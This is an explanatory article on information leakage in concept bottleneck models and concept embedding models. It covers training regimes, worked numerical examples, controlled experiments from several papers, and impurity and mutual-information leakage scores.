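# Information leakage in concept-based models and whether it undermines interpretability

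## Concept bottlenecks, leakage and the claims made about it

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts human-understandable concepts from an input and bases its final prediction on its representations of those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it predicts attributes such as wing color and beak shape, then uses them to predict the species. The approach is part of interpretable machine learning, which aims to let people follow how a model arrives at its output. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, which predicts the species directly from pixels, a concept-based model also gives users concept predictions that they can compare with the photograph and correct.

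*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reported that concept representations often carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. Researchers call this information leakage, and most who write about it consider it a defect that makes a model uninterpretable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) rejects that as a general rule and argues that a model often needs some leakage when the annotated concepts leave out something its prediction depends on.

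### A bird classifier with a bottleneck

The basic concept-based model is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Researchers were already predicting concepts first and labels second in 2009, for face recognition and animal identification, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the idea its current form, which resizes one layer of an existing neural network to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty for wrong concept values.

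Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays and on the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) dataset, which has since become the standard dataset for research on CBMs. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, each labeled with yes/no attributes. The raw labels are noisy, so they replaced them with the majority label for each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as showing black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They kept 112 attributes, which fall into 28 groups such as wing color and size.

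For a photograph of a raven, the input x is a grid of pixel values and the label y is "raven". The true concepts c are a list of 112 zeros and ones, with ones for concepts such as black wings, a black beak and large size. The CBM's concept encoder g uses the pixels to predict a value for each concept, written ĉ = g(x). Its label predictor f then uses those 112 values to predict the species, so the full prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). The middle layer is called a "bottleneck" because the pixels can affect the species prediction only through it.

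Suppose the encoder gets a raven's wings and beak right but puts its size at medium, and the model outputs "crow". A user who reads the concept list can find the mistake and correct it. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same two birds, in which changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, with every other concept held fixed, may change a CBM's prediction from crow to raven. The concepts also give the user an explanation of the prediction. In an example from *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022), the bird is a parrot because it has a pointed beak and red plumage.

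An alternative to a CBM is to train an ordinary classifier and look for the concepts afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations. On CUB, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, against about 3% for the CBMs. Even a successful probe does not show how to change only that concept inside the network, whereas a CBM has a designated place for each concept.

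### Three ways to train it

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. L_C is the concept loss, summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the label loss. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them.

| Training | What the concept encoder g minimizes | What the label predictor f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
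| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives predicted concepts, which contain errors. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this regime keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse because of this mismatch. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training f on the concepts the encoder predicts. The label does not influence the encoder in either regime.

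In joint training, the label loss also adjusts the concept values, and the constant λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, the setting with the best species accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

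The jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. A standard network without concept training misclassified 17.5%, so joint training closed most of the gap between the other two bottleneck models and the standard network. The joint model's concept error was 3.1%, slightly below the 3.4% of the other two. Whatever effect the label loss had on the joint model's concept values, it did not make them less accurate than those of the other two models.

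### What passes through the bottleneck

A concept such as "black wings" is either true or false, but the encoder's raw output is an unbounded score called a logit. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts a logit ℓ into a probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold, normally 0.5, turns the probability into a yes or a no. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) call the probabilities soft concept values and the yes/no values hard concept values. A hard CBM passes on yes/no values, a soft CBM probabilities, and a logit CBM logits.

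These names usually imply something about training too. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for a model whose label predictor is trained on true concepts, and "soft CBM" and "logit CBM" for models trained jointly. The "independent CBM", the usual low-leakage baseline in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, is somewhere between. It passes concept probabilities to the label predictor, but that predictor was trained on true 0/1 concept labels, so it could not learn to use any information hidden in the probabilities.

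The form of the concept values can affect accuracy. When Koh and colleagues switched their joint CUB model from logits to probabilities, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1 makes optimization harder. Hard values discard even more information, including the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues point out that this uncertainty can be legitimate evidence about the label, for example when one class consists of exactly the cases where a concept is hard to determine.

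Two further designs widen the bottleneck on purpose. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues represents each concept by a vector, that is, a list of numbers. For concept i the encoder computes two vectors from the input, ĉᵢ⁺ for the case in which the concept is present and ĉᵢ⁻ for the case in which it is absent. From the pair it also computes a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and it mixes the vectors accordingly:

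ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

The label predictor receives the concatenated mixed vectors of all concepts. In one setting from the 2026 experiments, with 22 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it receives 352 numbers, whereas in a plain CBM it would receive 22. Users still read the probabilities p̂ᵢ as the explanation. But each concept's two vectors depend on the photograph, so two large birds can have quite different vectors for "large", and the label predictor can use the difference.

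A hybrid CBM keeps one value per concept, adds unsupervised activations, and feeds both to the label predictor. Only the label loss shapes the extra activations. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this design in 2021, hoping that the extra activations would capture the information missing from the named concepts and leave the concept values free of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga trained hybrid CBMs on birds, some with 500 extra activations and 22 concepts. Koh and colleagues had already considered a side channel from input to label as a remedy for missing concepts, but noted that it may also carry information about the named concepts, which would prevent anyone from cleanly changing one concept alone.

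The residual is the part of a representation that belongs to no annotated concept and does not change when someone corrects a concept. It is easy to identify in a hybrid CBM, but it has no separate location in a CEM because each vector mixes the concept with other information.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies, then recomputes the label. In a hard or soft CBM, the person sets the concept to 0 or 1. In a CEM, the person sets the probability p̂ᵢ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the concept's two vectors. Suppose the encoder gives "large" a probability of 0.1, but an expert knows that the bird is large. The label predictor first receives a blend of 90% "absent" vector and 10% "present" vector. After the correction, it receives only the "present" vector, ĉᵢ⁺. To prepare CEMs for interventions, a procedure called RandInt randomly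 replaces predicted probabilities with the true concept values during training. In the 2026 experiments, each probability had a one in four chance of being replaced.

Logit CBMs are harder to intervene on because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th percentile of its values over the training data when the concept is absent, and to the 95th when it is present. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) regard this as a workaround for a deeper problem, which is that if a score may depend on more than its concept, the concept's true value does not determine what the score should be.

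On CUB, researchers correct related concepts as a group, because an expert who looks at a wing reports its color rather than answering a yes/no question for each possible color. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes visible in the photograph, but still called their results optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and all birds of a species have the same concept values.

An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show cause and effect in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the "swelling" value can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as the two are correlated. An intervention can also be useful without correcting a wrong value. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that a radiologist might tell the model about a bone spur as a hint before it processes the X-ray.

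A model's intervenability is how much its label predictions improve as people set more concepts to their true values. Researchers usually plot it as a curve of label accuracy against the share of corrected concepts. The field normally judges these models by properties such as intervenability, label accuracy and concept accuracy, because there is no agreed way to measure interpretability itself. Parisini and colleagues do offer a definition, under which a CBM is interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely and deterministically to the activation of meaningful concepts.

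### Missing concepts and two kinds of leakage

To say precisely what a representation "carries", the literature borrows two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that always lands heads has none, and a bird drawn evenly from 200 species has about 7.6. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else:

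I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

Here H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. The mutual information is zero if C and Y are independent, and equals H(Y) if C completely determines Y. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C), is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X when C is already known.

A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C), with X as the input, is above zero, meaning that the photograph contains information about the species that the true concepts lack. Two species might match on every recorded attribute but differ in an eye-ring that nobody annotated. In slides for a 2026 conference, *Position* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga compares I(X;Y) with I(C;Y). When the input determines the concepts, the gap between these two quantities is exactly I(Y;X|C).

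The 112-attribute version of CUB is complete by construction, because the majority vote gives each species its own fixed profile and anyone who knows all 112 true values therefore knows the species. To study incomplete concept sets, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the 28 attribute groups, which left 7 groups and 22 concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that CBMs implicitly assume completeness and that real problems often violate this assumption. Espinosa Zarlenga calls incompleteness the typical case, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from local biopsy concepts, such as tumor grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread,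 which those concepts do not reveal.

Ordinary CBM training does not prevent a concept's representation from holding such extra information. The concept loss rewards the encoder for making the concept predictable from its representation, but does not penalize it for including other information there. Almudévar and colleagues observe that in the worst case a single representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

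Leakage takes two forms, which can occur together. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it. Task leakage, which Parisini and colleagues call concepts-task leakage, means that the representation tells more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Interconcept leakage means that the representation tells more about some other concept j than the true concept i does:

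I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), for some j different from i

Black wings are evidence for a black beak, and for "raven" over "flamingo", so a faithful representation of "black wings" will carry some information about both the beak and the species. Only information beyond what the concept itself provides counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the extra activations of a hybrid CBM as a representation that all the concepts share and that may contain leakage of either form.

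Makonnen and colleagues define leakage slightly differently, as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the representations add about the label once all the true concepts are known. If the concept set is complete, the representations can add nothing about the label, so this quantity is zero for every model. Task leakage defined one concept at a time can still be present, for instance if the representation of "black wings" also contains information about the beak.

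### Two coins

A small example, adapted from a synthetic task by Parisini and colleagues, shows how leakage can coexist with perfect concept accuracy. Let c1 and c2 be two fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the label be y = c1 OR c2. The input reveals both coins. Parisini and colleagues annotated both concepts, but here only c1 is annotated, and it is the model's only concept. The encoder outputs the scores in the third column below, and the label predictor outputs y = 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.2.

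| c1, c2 | True y | Score for c1 | Predicted y | Predicted y after someone writes in the true c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the score predicts c1 correctly in every case, so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect by the usual measure. But the four scores are all different, so the score also reveals c2, and therefore the label. Since y equals 1 in three of the four cases, its entropy is 0.811 bits, and the score carries all of it. When the true c1 is 1, the label is certain. When it is 0, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. The true c1 therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the label. The score's extra 0.5 bits are task leakage, and they equal the amount by which the concept set is incomplete.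 If c2 were also annotated, the same score would show interconcept leakage too, because it carries one bit about c2 and the true c1 carries none.

In this model, 0.35 means that c1 is false and c2 is true, so a user who reads it as a 35% chance that c1 is true would be misled.

Joint training can favor such scores. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for predictions of this type, the blurred scores raise concept loss by about 0.35 bits on average compared with perfect ones, but they lower label loss by 0.5 bits. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ is below about 1.4. Scores closer to 0 and 1 would add less concept loss for the same reduction in label loss, provided that the label predictor can tell them apart.

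The label predictor is right in all four cases on the original scores. If someone intervenes by replacing those scores with the true values of c1, 0 or 1, the difference between 0.05 and 0.35 disappears and the model gets the second case wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the supplied value was correct and the model had already predicted c1 correctly. But 75% is the best any label predictor could do with c1 alone, so the intervention removes only the gain from leakage.

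The loss depends on where the encoder puts c2. Suppose the score for c1 is exactly 0 or 1 and a separate activation, called a residual, holds c2. A label predictor that outputs 1 when either number is 1 is then right in all four cases. It stays right after an intervention because replacing the score for c1 does not change the residual. A hybrid CBM can encode c2 this way, though the joint objective does not require it. Even then, the model uses information that its only named concept does not cover.

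### The claims on either side

Almudévar and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues, among others, argue that leakage makes interventions unreliable. Overwriting a concept's representation may also overwrite unrelated information stored there, so the prediction can change for reasons other than the concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues, Makonnen and colleagues, and Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, argue in different forms that leakage makes explanations unfaithful to the model. If the label predictor uses information outside the named concepts, the concepts a user sees are not the full basis of the prediction, and the probability predicted for a concept is no longer the probability that the concept is present.

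Parisini and colleagues also warn that a leaky model may be unsafe for critical decisions, such as clinical ones, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts Marconato and colleagues among those with safety concerns. The fear is that doctors cannot supervise a decision based on hidden information, and that this information may include shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

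Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claims about interventions and explanations, but not the one about safety, and argues that a model needs some leakage to predict accurately when its concepts are incomplete. Developers should therefore aim to control leakage so that it is what the 2026 paper calls benign, meaning that the label information the concepts lack is kept where interventions do not destroy it.

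## Controlled experiments that show leakage and its causes

In most controlled tests for leakage, researchers give a model concepts that are not enough to predict the label, then measure how well it predicts the label. If it does better than the true concepts allow, its concept values must carry additional information about the label.

### One X-ray concept at a time

The first such test appeared in May 2021, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Margeloiu and colleagues used a task from Koh and colleagues, in which a CBM grades knee arthritis on X-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. For each concept, they retrained the CBM with only that concept in the bottleneck and compared it with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives only the concept's true value.

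With one true concept, the oracle's root-mean-square error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained CBM should have done no better, but its error was between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten concepts, its error fell only to 0.42, while the oracle's fell to 0.16. The joint model therefore passed almost as much information about the grade through one number as through ten.

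The independent and sequential models, whose encoders get no feedback from the label, had errors much closer to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that independent training may be the only way to build a CBM that works as intended. They acknowledged that the result depends on λ, which they set to 1. The test also used only one concept out of ten, far fewer than anyone would use in practice. They reported only label errors for these models, so the test doesn't show whether the single concept value stayed accurate.

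### Probabilities that preserve the input

A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained a CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts had the correct value "no" for every image and contained no information about the label. A model that used only these correct values would be right half the time, but a sequentially trained CBM, whose encoder was trained without the odd/even labels, was right 69% of the time.

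The leakage occurs because an encoder's probability for a concept depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the probability of a 4 varies with shape even among images that are not 4s, and the label predictor can learn which shapes tend to be odd. Mahinpei and colleagues found that both concept scores correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

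Because 4 is even and 5 is odd, the team repeated the test with meaningless concepts. Each was true of the images on one side of a random plane through pixel space. On images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, a model given one random concept predicted odd or even with 56% accuracy when the concept was a yes/no value and 59% when it was a probability. With 100 random concepts, accuracy was 78% with yes/no values and 92% with probabilities, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels directly.

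The 78% is not leakage by the definitions given earlier, although Mahinpei and colleagues took it as a sign that hard concepts can leak too. A yes/no value that matches its concept carries no more information than the concept does. Together, a hundred yes/no facts describe an image quite well, even if each is meaningless.

How much information leaks also depends on engineering choices, such as the range of the concept scores. In another of their toy datasets, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The predicted concept scores identified the right concept only 87% of the time but predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy. When the team squeezed the same scores into the range from 0 to 1, label accuracy fell to 89.5%. High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant to the label.

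In 2022 Lockhart and colleagues showed the effect in two-dimensional data. In their simplest dataset, Blobs, the points form four clusters, two above a line, where the concept is true, and two below it, where it is false. Each side has one cluster with label 0 and one with label 1, so the concept does not help to predict the label. Below the line, the far cluster has label 0 and the near one has label 1. Above the line, the labels are reversed. The encoder is more confident about points farther from the line, so each cluster gets a different range of concept probabilities, and the probability alone is enough to determine the label.

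Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes this information, but it also removes the encoder's legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep that uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They switched off random neurons in the trained encoder, recorded its yes-or-no output, repeated this many times and passed on the average. The table gives the resulting label accuracy; guessing would score about 50%.

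| Data | Yes/no values | Probabilities | Averaged yes/no values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs: the concept is unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 85.6% | 49.7% |
| Blobs in which the concept is always false | 47.4% | 98.1% | 48.7% |
| Odd or even digits, without 3s and 4s | 50.5% | 67.3% | 50.2% |
| Blobs in which one label's points have an undecidable concept | 51.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Blobs in which one label's points are slightly ambiguous | 48.6% | 99.5% | 59.5% |

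In the first three rows, any accuracy above chance must come from leakage, and averaging removes it. In the fourth row, uncertainty about the concept identifies the label, and averaging keeps most of that benefit. In the last row, averaging recovers little, and the experiment does not show how much of the remaining 40 points is leakage and how much is legitimate uncertainty that the method missed. Lockhart and colleagues did not test the method on photographs. They used a nearest-neighbor lookup as the label predictor because it needs no training, whereas CBMs normally use a neural network.

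### Remedies that fell short

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two remedies that change the bottleneck. One was the hybrid CBM, with a single spare activation. For each example, they drew three independent random numbers, defined one concept per number (whether it is positive), and made the label true when at least two were positive. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the label when they agree but has to guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

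A joint CBM with those two concepts and no spare activation got more than 90% right. Each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Adding a spare activation lowered these AUCs to 0.68–0.69. In a model with all three concepts annotated, the values for the first two concepts still predicted the third with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66. The spare activation therefore removed much of the leakage that the missing concept had added, but not the leakage that occurs even when all three concepts are annotated.

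Mahinpei and colleagues also reported that the spare activation did not reliably encode the missing concept, because its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. This figure is ambiguous because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. Training does not determine whether a high activation means "positive" or "negative", and a label predictor can reverse the sign. If ± 0.4 is the standard deviation, the activation must often have encoded the missing concept, in some runs with the sign reversed.

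The other remedy, concept whitening, removes correlations between activations and aligns some of them with named concepts. On images of the digits 1 to 6, with "less than 4" as the label, the team aligned two activations with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". A separate network could still recover all three concepts from any one activation with over 95% accuracy. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Another is that each activation in this method is a small grid of values, while the usual purity checks use a single summary of the grid. The 95% figure probably overstates how much of this information the model could use, because the separate network received the full grid and the model's label predictor received only its average.

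The same paper uses leakage to check the concept set. If probabilities predict the label much better than yes/no values do, the concepts may be a poor fit for the task, and an expert may be able to improve them. In the paper's example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. "Is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" do not predict sales at all, but "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" predict them perfectly.

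### Which pixels a concept depends on

Margeloiu and colleagues tested on CUB whether a model that predicts striped wings has detected stripes on the wings, as users will assume. They applied saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for wing pattern highlighted the whole bird, and the maps for leg color did not highlight the leg.

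The independent CBM had the same problem as the joint one, so the label loss cannot be the cause. The annotations are a more likely cause. All birds of a species share the same concept annotations, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern. Margeloiu and colleagues warned that existing saliency methods may be ill suited to CBMs. Two years later, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) obtained similar saliency maps in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. Some concept predictions depended on the entire bird and others on a seemingly unrelated part, such as the eye.

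In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered images instead of using saliency maps. They covered the body part that a concept describes with a black patch, measured how much the predicted probability changed, and then did the same with an unrelated part. In a standard CBM on CUB, covering the relevant part changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the predicted tail color stayed the same after the tail was removed. The gap was wider on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, with a change of 0.144 for the relevant region and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

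Correlations between concepts explain part of this. Raman and colleagues proved that if other concepts predict a given concept well enough, an encoder can predict it with low error without using its part of the image. Training data with more varied combinations of concepts also made the predictions more consistent. But the problem remained when they generated images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, with each shape chosen independently. All their encoders reached perfect accuracy, yet changing only the pixels outside a concept's own position could shift its predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. An algorithm had searched for the changes with the largest effect, and the resulting images can look nothing like real ones, so these shifts are weak evidence of how often ordinary pictures mislead the encoder.

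Raman and colleagues call the worst-case score "locality leakage", but they stress that it concerns a different phenomenon from information leakage. The score for deeper networks stayed near 1 even when they added a direct connection from input to label, which can reduce information leakage. An encoder that infers tail color from a bird's head may reveal no more about the species than the tail color does, while an encoder that uses only the tail may still leak information through its probabilities.

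### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested which conditions increase leakage. They trained soft and logit CBMs on five datasets: a tabular dataset adapted from the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues, two sets of images of computer-generated shapes (dSprites and 3dshapes), CUB, and HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images. They scored each model for task leakage and interconcept leakage. Both scores compare the mutual information in the learned concept values with that in the true ones. They counted one group of models as leakier than another if at least one score was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. They did not study encoders too weak to learn the concepts, a flaw they say can lead to failures of locality, but they studied four other causes of leakage.

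Weak concept supervision is the most obvious cause of leakage, since a small λ lets the model distort concept values with little penalty, as in the two-coin example. Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised λ, but it leveled off above zero. This is unsurprising, because a very large λ amounts to sequential training, and the digit experiment showed that probabilities leak under sequential training too. Raising λ beyond about 10 often made results worse. On the tabular data, only three of five training runs then reached 90% label accuracy, and on 3dshapes, very strong supervision made soft models leak more again.

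Leakage also increases when concept values can carry more information than the concepts require. Logits of 6 and 9, for example, both mean an almost certain "yes", and the difference between them changes the concept loss by less than 0.004 bits. A label predictor can easily distinguish them, so the encoder can use the difference to store extra information. As probabilities, they are 0.998 and 0.9999, which are much harder to distinguish. In the experiments, logit and soft CBMs leaked about equally at low λ, but raising λ reduced leakage less in logit CBMs, and their leakage floor was higher.

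The vectors of a CEM can hold even more information. In CEMs, stronger concept supervision was associated with more information about other concepts in each vector, the opposite of what happened in CBMs. Parisini and colleagues suggest that the extra information moves from the concept probabilities into the vectors.

To study incomplete concept sets, they removed one of three concepts from the tabular data, two of five from dSprites, two of six from 3dshapes, 90 of 112 from CUB and 8 of 18 from HAM10K. Even a label predictor given the true values of the remaining concepts then got only 66% to 84% of labels right, compared with nearly all before. They compared soft CBMs with full and reduced concept sets at three values of λ on each dataset. The models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the difference was clearest at low and intermediate λ.

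A complete concept set determines the label, so extra information helps mainly when the model predicts some concepts badly or cannot combine them properly. If the set is incomplete, some label loss remains even when every concept is correct and the label predictor is ideal. Only more information from the input can reduce this remaining loss, and in a CBM that information has to pass through the concept values.

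The fourth cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Many developers choose a linear one, which adds up weighted concept values and compares the total with a threshold, because people can read its weights. Suppose that a label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the true yes/no values gets all four combinations right. But the encoder is a deep network and can make up for this by shifting its scores:

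| Concepts that are true | Score for concept 1 | Score for concept 2 | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | false |
| only concept 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | true |
| only concept 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | true |
| both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | false |

A threshold of 1.2 on the total now gives the correct label every time, and every score is on the correct side of 0.5. But this comes with interconcept leakage even though the concept set is complete, because each score also reveals whether the other concept is true.

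Parisini and colleagues tested this cause by adding products of concepts to the labeling rules of the three synthetic datasets. Models with a linear label predictor leaked more under the new rules in 7 of 9 comparisons. They could not use CUB and HAM10K for this test because a linear predictor is already nearly perfect on them.

However, one of the three new rules is a doubtful test. In the tabular data, the label is true when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2, which happens exactly when c₃ and at least one of the other two concepts are true. The linear rule c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3 gives the same answer in all eight cases, so a linear predictor is not too simple for this task. Something else must explain the 69% accuracy that Parisini and colleagues report for a linear predictor trained on the true concepts. Three of the nine comparisons use this dataset.

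### From leakage to interpretability

These experiments support the conclusion that leakage is common when concept values are probabilities, logits or vectors, and that it has known causes. Most of the experimenters make the further assumption that leakage destroys interpretability, which Espinosa Zarlenga disputes. Parisini and colleagues define interpretability so that a leaky model automatically lacks it, regardless of what its users can learn from the explanations or achieve by correcting the concepts.

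Some of the 2021 results bear directly on the claim. In the concept whitening experiment, "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for whether a digit is less than 4, but the label predictor gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Anyone who treated those weights as an explanation would be misled. The weights come from a single training run, which Mahinpei and colleagues picked because both concepts had aligned well.

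On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how important each concept was to each model with how important it was to the concept oracle. The R² between the two (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.24 for the joint model and 0.47 for the sequential one. This fits the view that joint training distorts the role of the concepts. But they did not report how well two oracles with different random starting points agree, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to leakage.

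## Leakage scores and what they measure

Researchers need to quantify leakage to compare or tune models. Task leakage and interconcept leakage are defined using mutual information, which can't be computed exactly without knowing how often every combination of values occurs. Nobody knows this for concept values computed from photographs, so researchers can only estimate these quantities or use substitutes, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes.

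### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed two scores for information about the wrong concepts, which they call impurity. The oracle impurity score (OIS) takes three steps for a model with k concepts:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the true value of j from the model's representation of i, and record its AUC on test data. The results fill a k × k table.
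2. Fill a second table in the same way, but predict j from the true value of i.
3. Subtract the second table from the first, square the differences, add them up, take the square root and multiply by 2/k.

The second table, the "oracle", accounts for black wings really being evidence for a black beak. No difference can exceed 0.5, so the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose both coins in the two-coin example are annotated and each concept's representation reveals both coins. Each representation then predicts the other coin with an AUC of 1, whereas the true value of one fair coin predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. Two of the four AUC differences are therefore 0.5, and the OIS is 0.71. It would reach 1 only if each representation also failed to predict its own concept. Because the differences are squared, a representation raises the score whether it carries too much information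 or too little.

The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several representations. For each concept, it excludes representations whose correlation with the true concept exceeds a threshold, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 should mean no impurity.

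Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on representations they had built by hand to encode five correlated yes/no concepts. In the pure version, a concept's value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was true and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so that any value revealed all five. From the pure version to the impure one, the OIS rose from 0.047 to 0.226 and the NIS from 0.66 to 0.72. Four older scores from research on disentanglement, which aims to separate independent factors in data, changed by less than half a percentage point.

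An ideal classifier would have given the impure version an OIS of about 0.75. The measured value is less than a third of that, presumably because the slots are only 0.003 wide, too narrow for a small network to distinguish. The OIS therefore measures the information a small network can extract from a representation, which may be much less than the representation contains. This may be acceptable, since a model's label predictor is often a small network too.

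The NIS of 0.66 for the pure version is harder to defend. Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so ordinary correlations between concepts raise it. Imperfect concept learning also raises it, because a representation that has a correlation of 0.8 with its own concept is not excluded at thresholds above 0.8, and the classifier can use it to predict that concept.

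Neither score detects which part of an image a concept prediction depends on. Raman and colleagues computed both scores for encoders of different depths on images of two shapes. Both scores indicated no impurity, even for encoders with high locality leakage, because the scores only compare predictions with true concepts and don't involve altering the image. Researchers still use both to measure leakage, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

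### Scores based on mutual information

The OIS does not involve the label, so it can't detect task leakage, which Parisini and colleagues consider the more important kind. They proposed a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for task leakage and an interconcept leakage score (ICL). For concept i, the first is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y))

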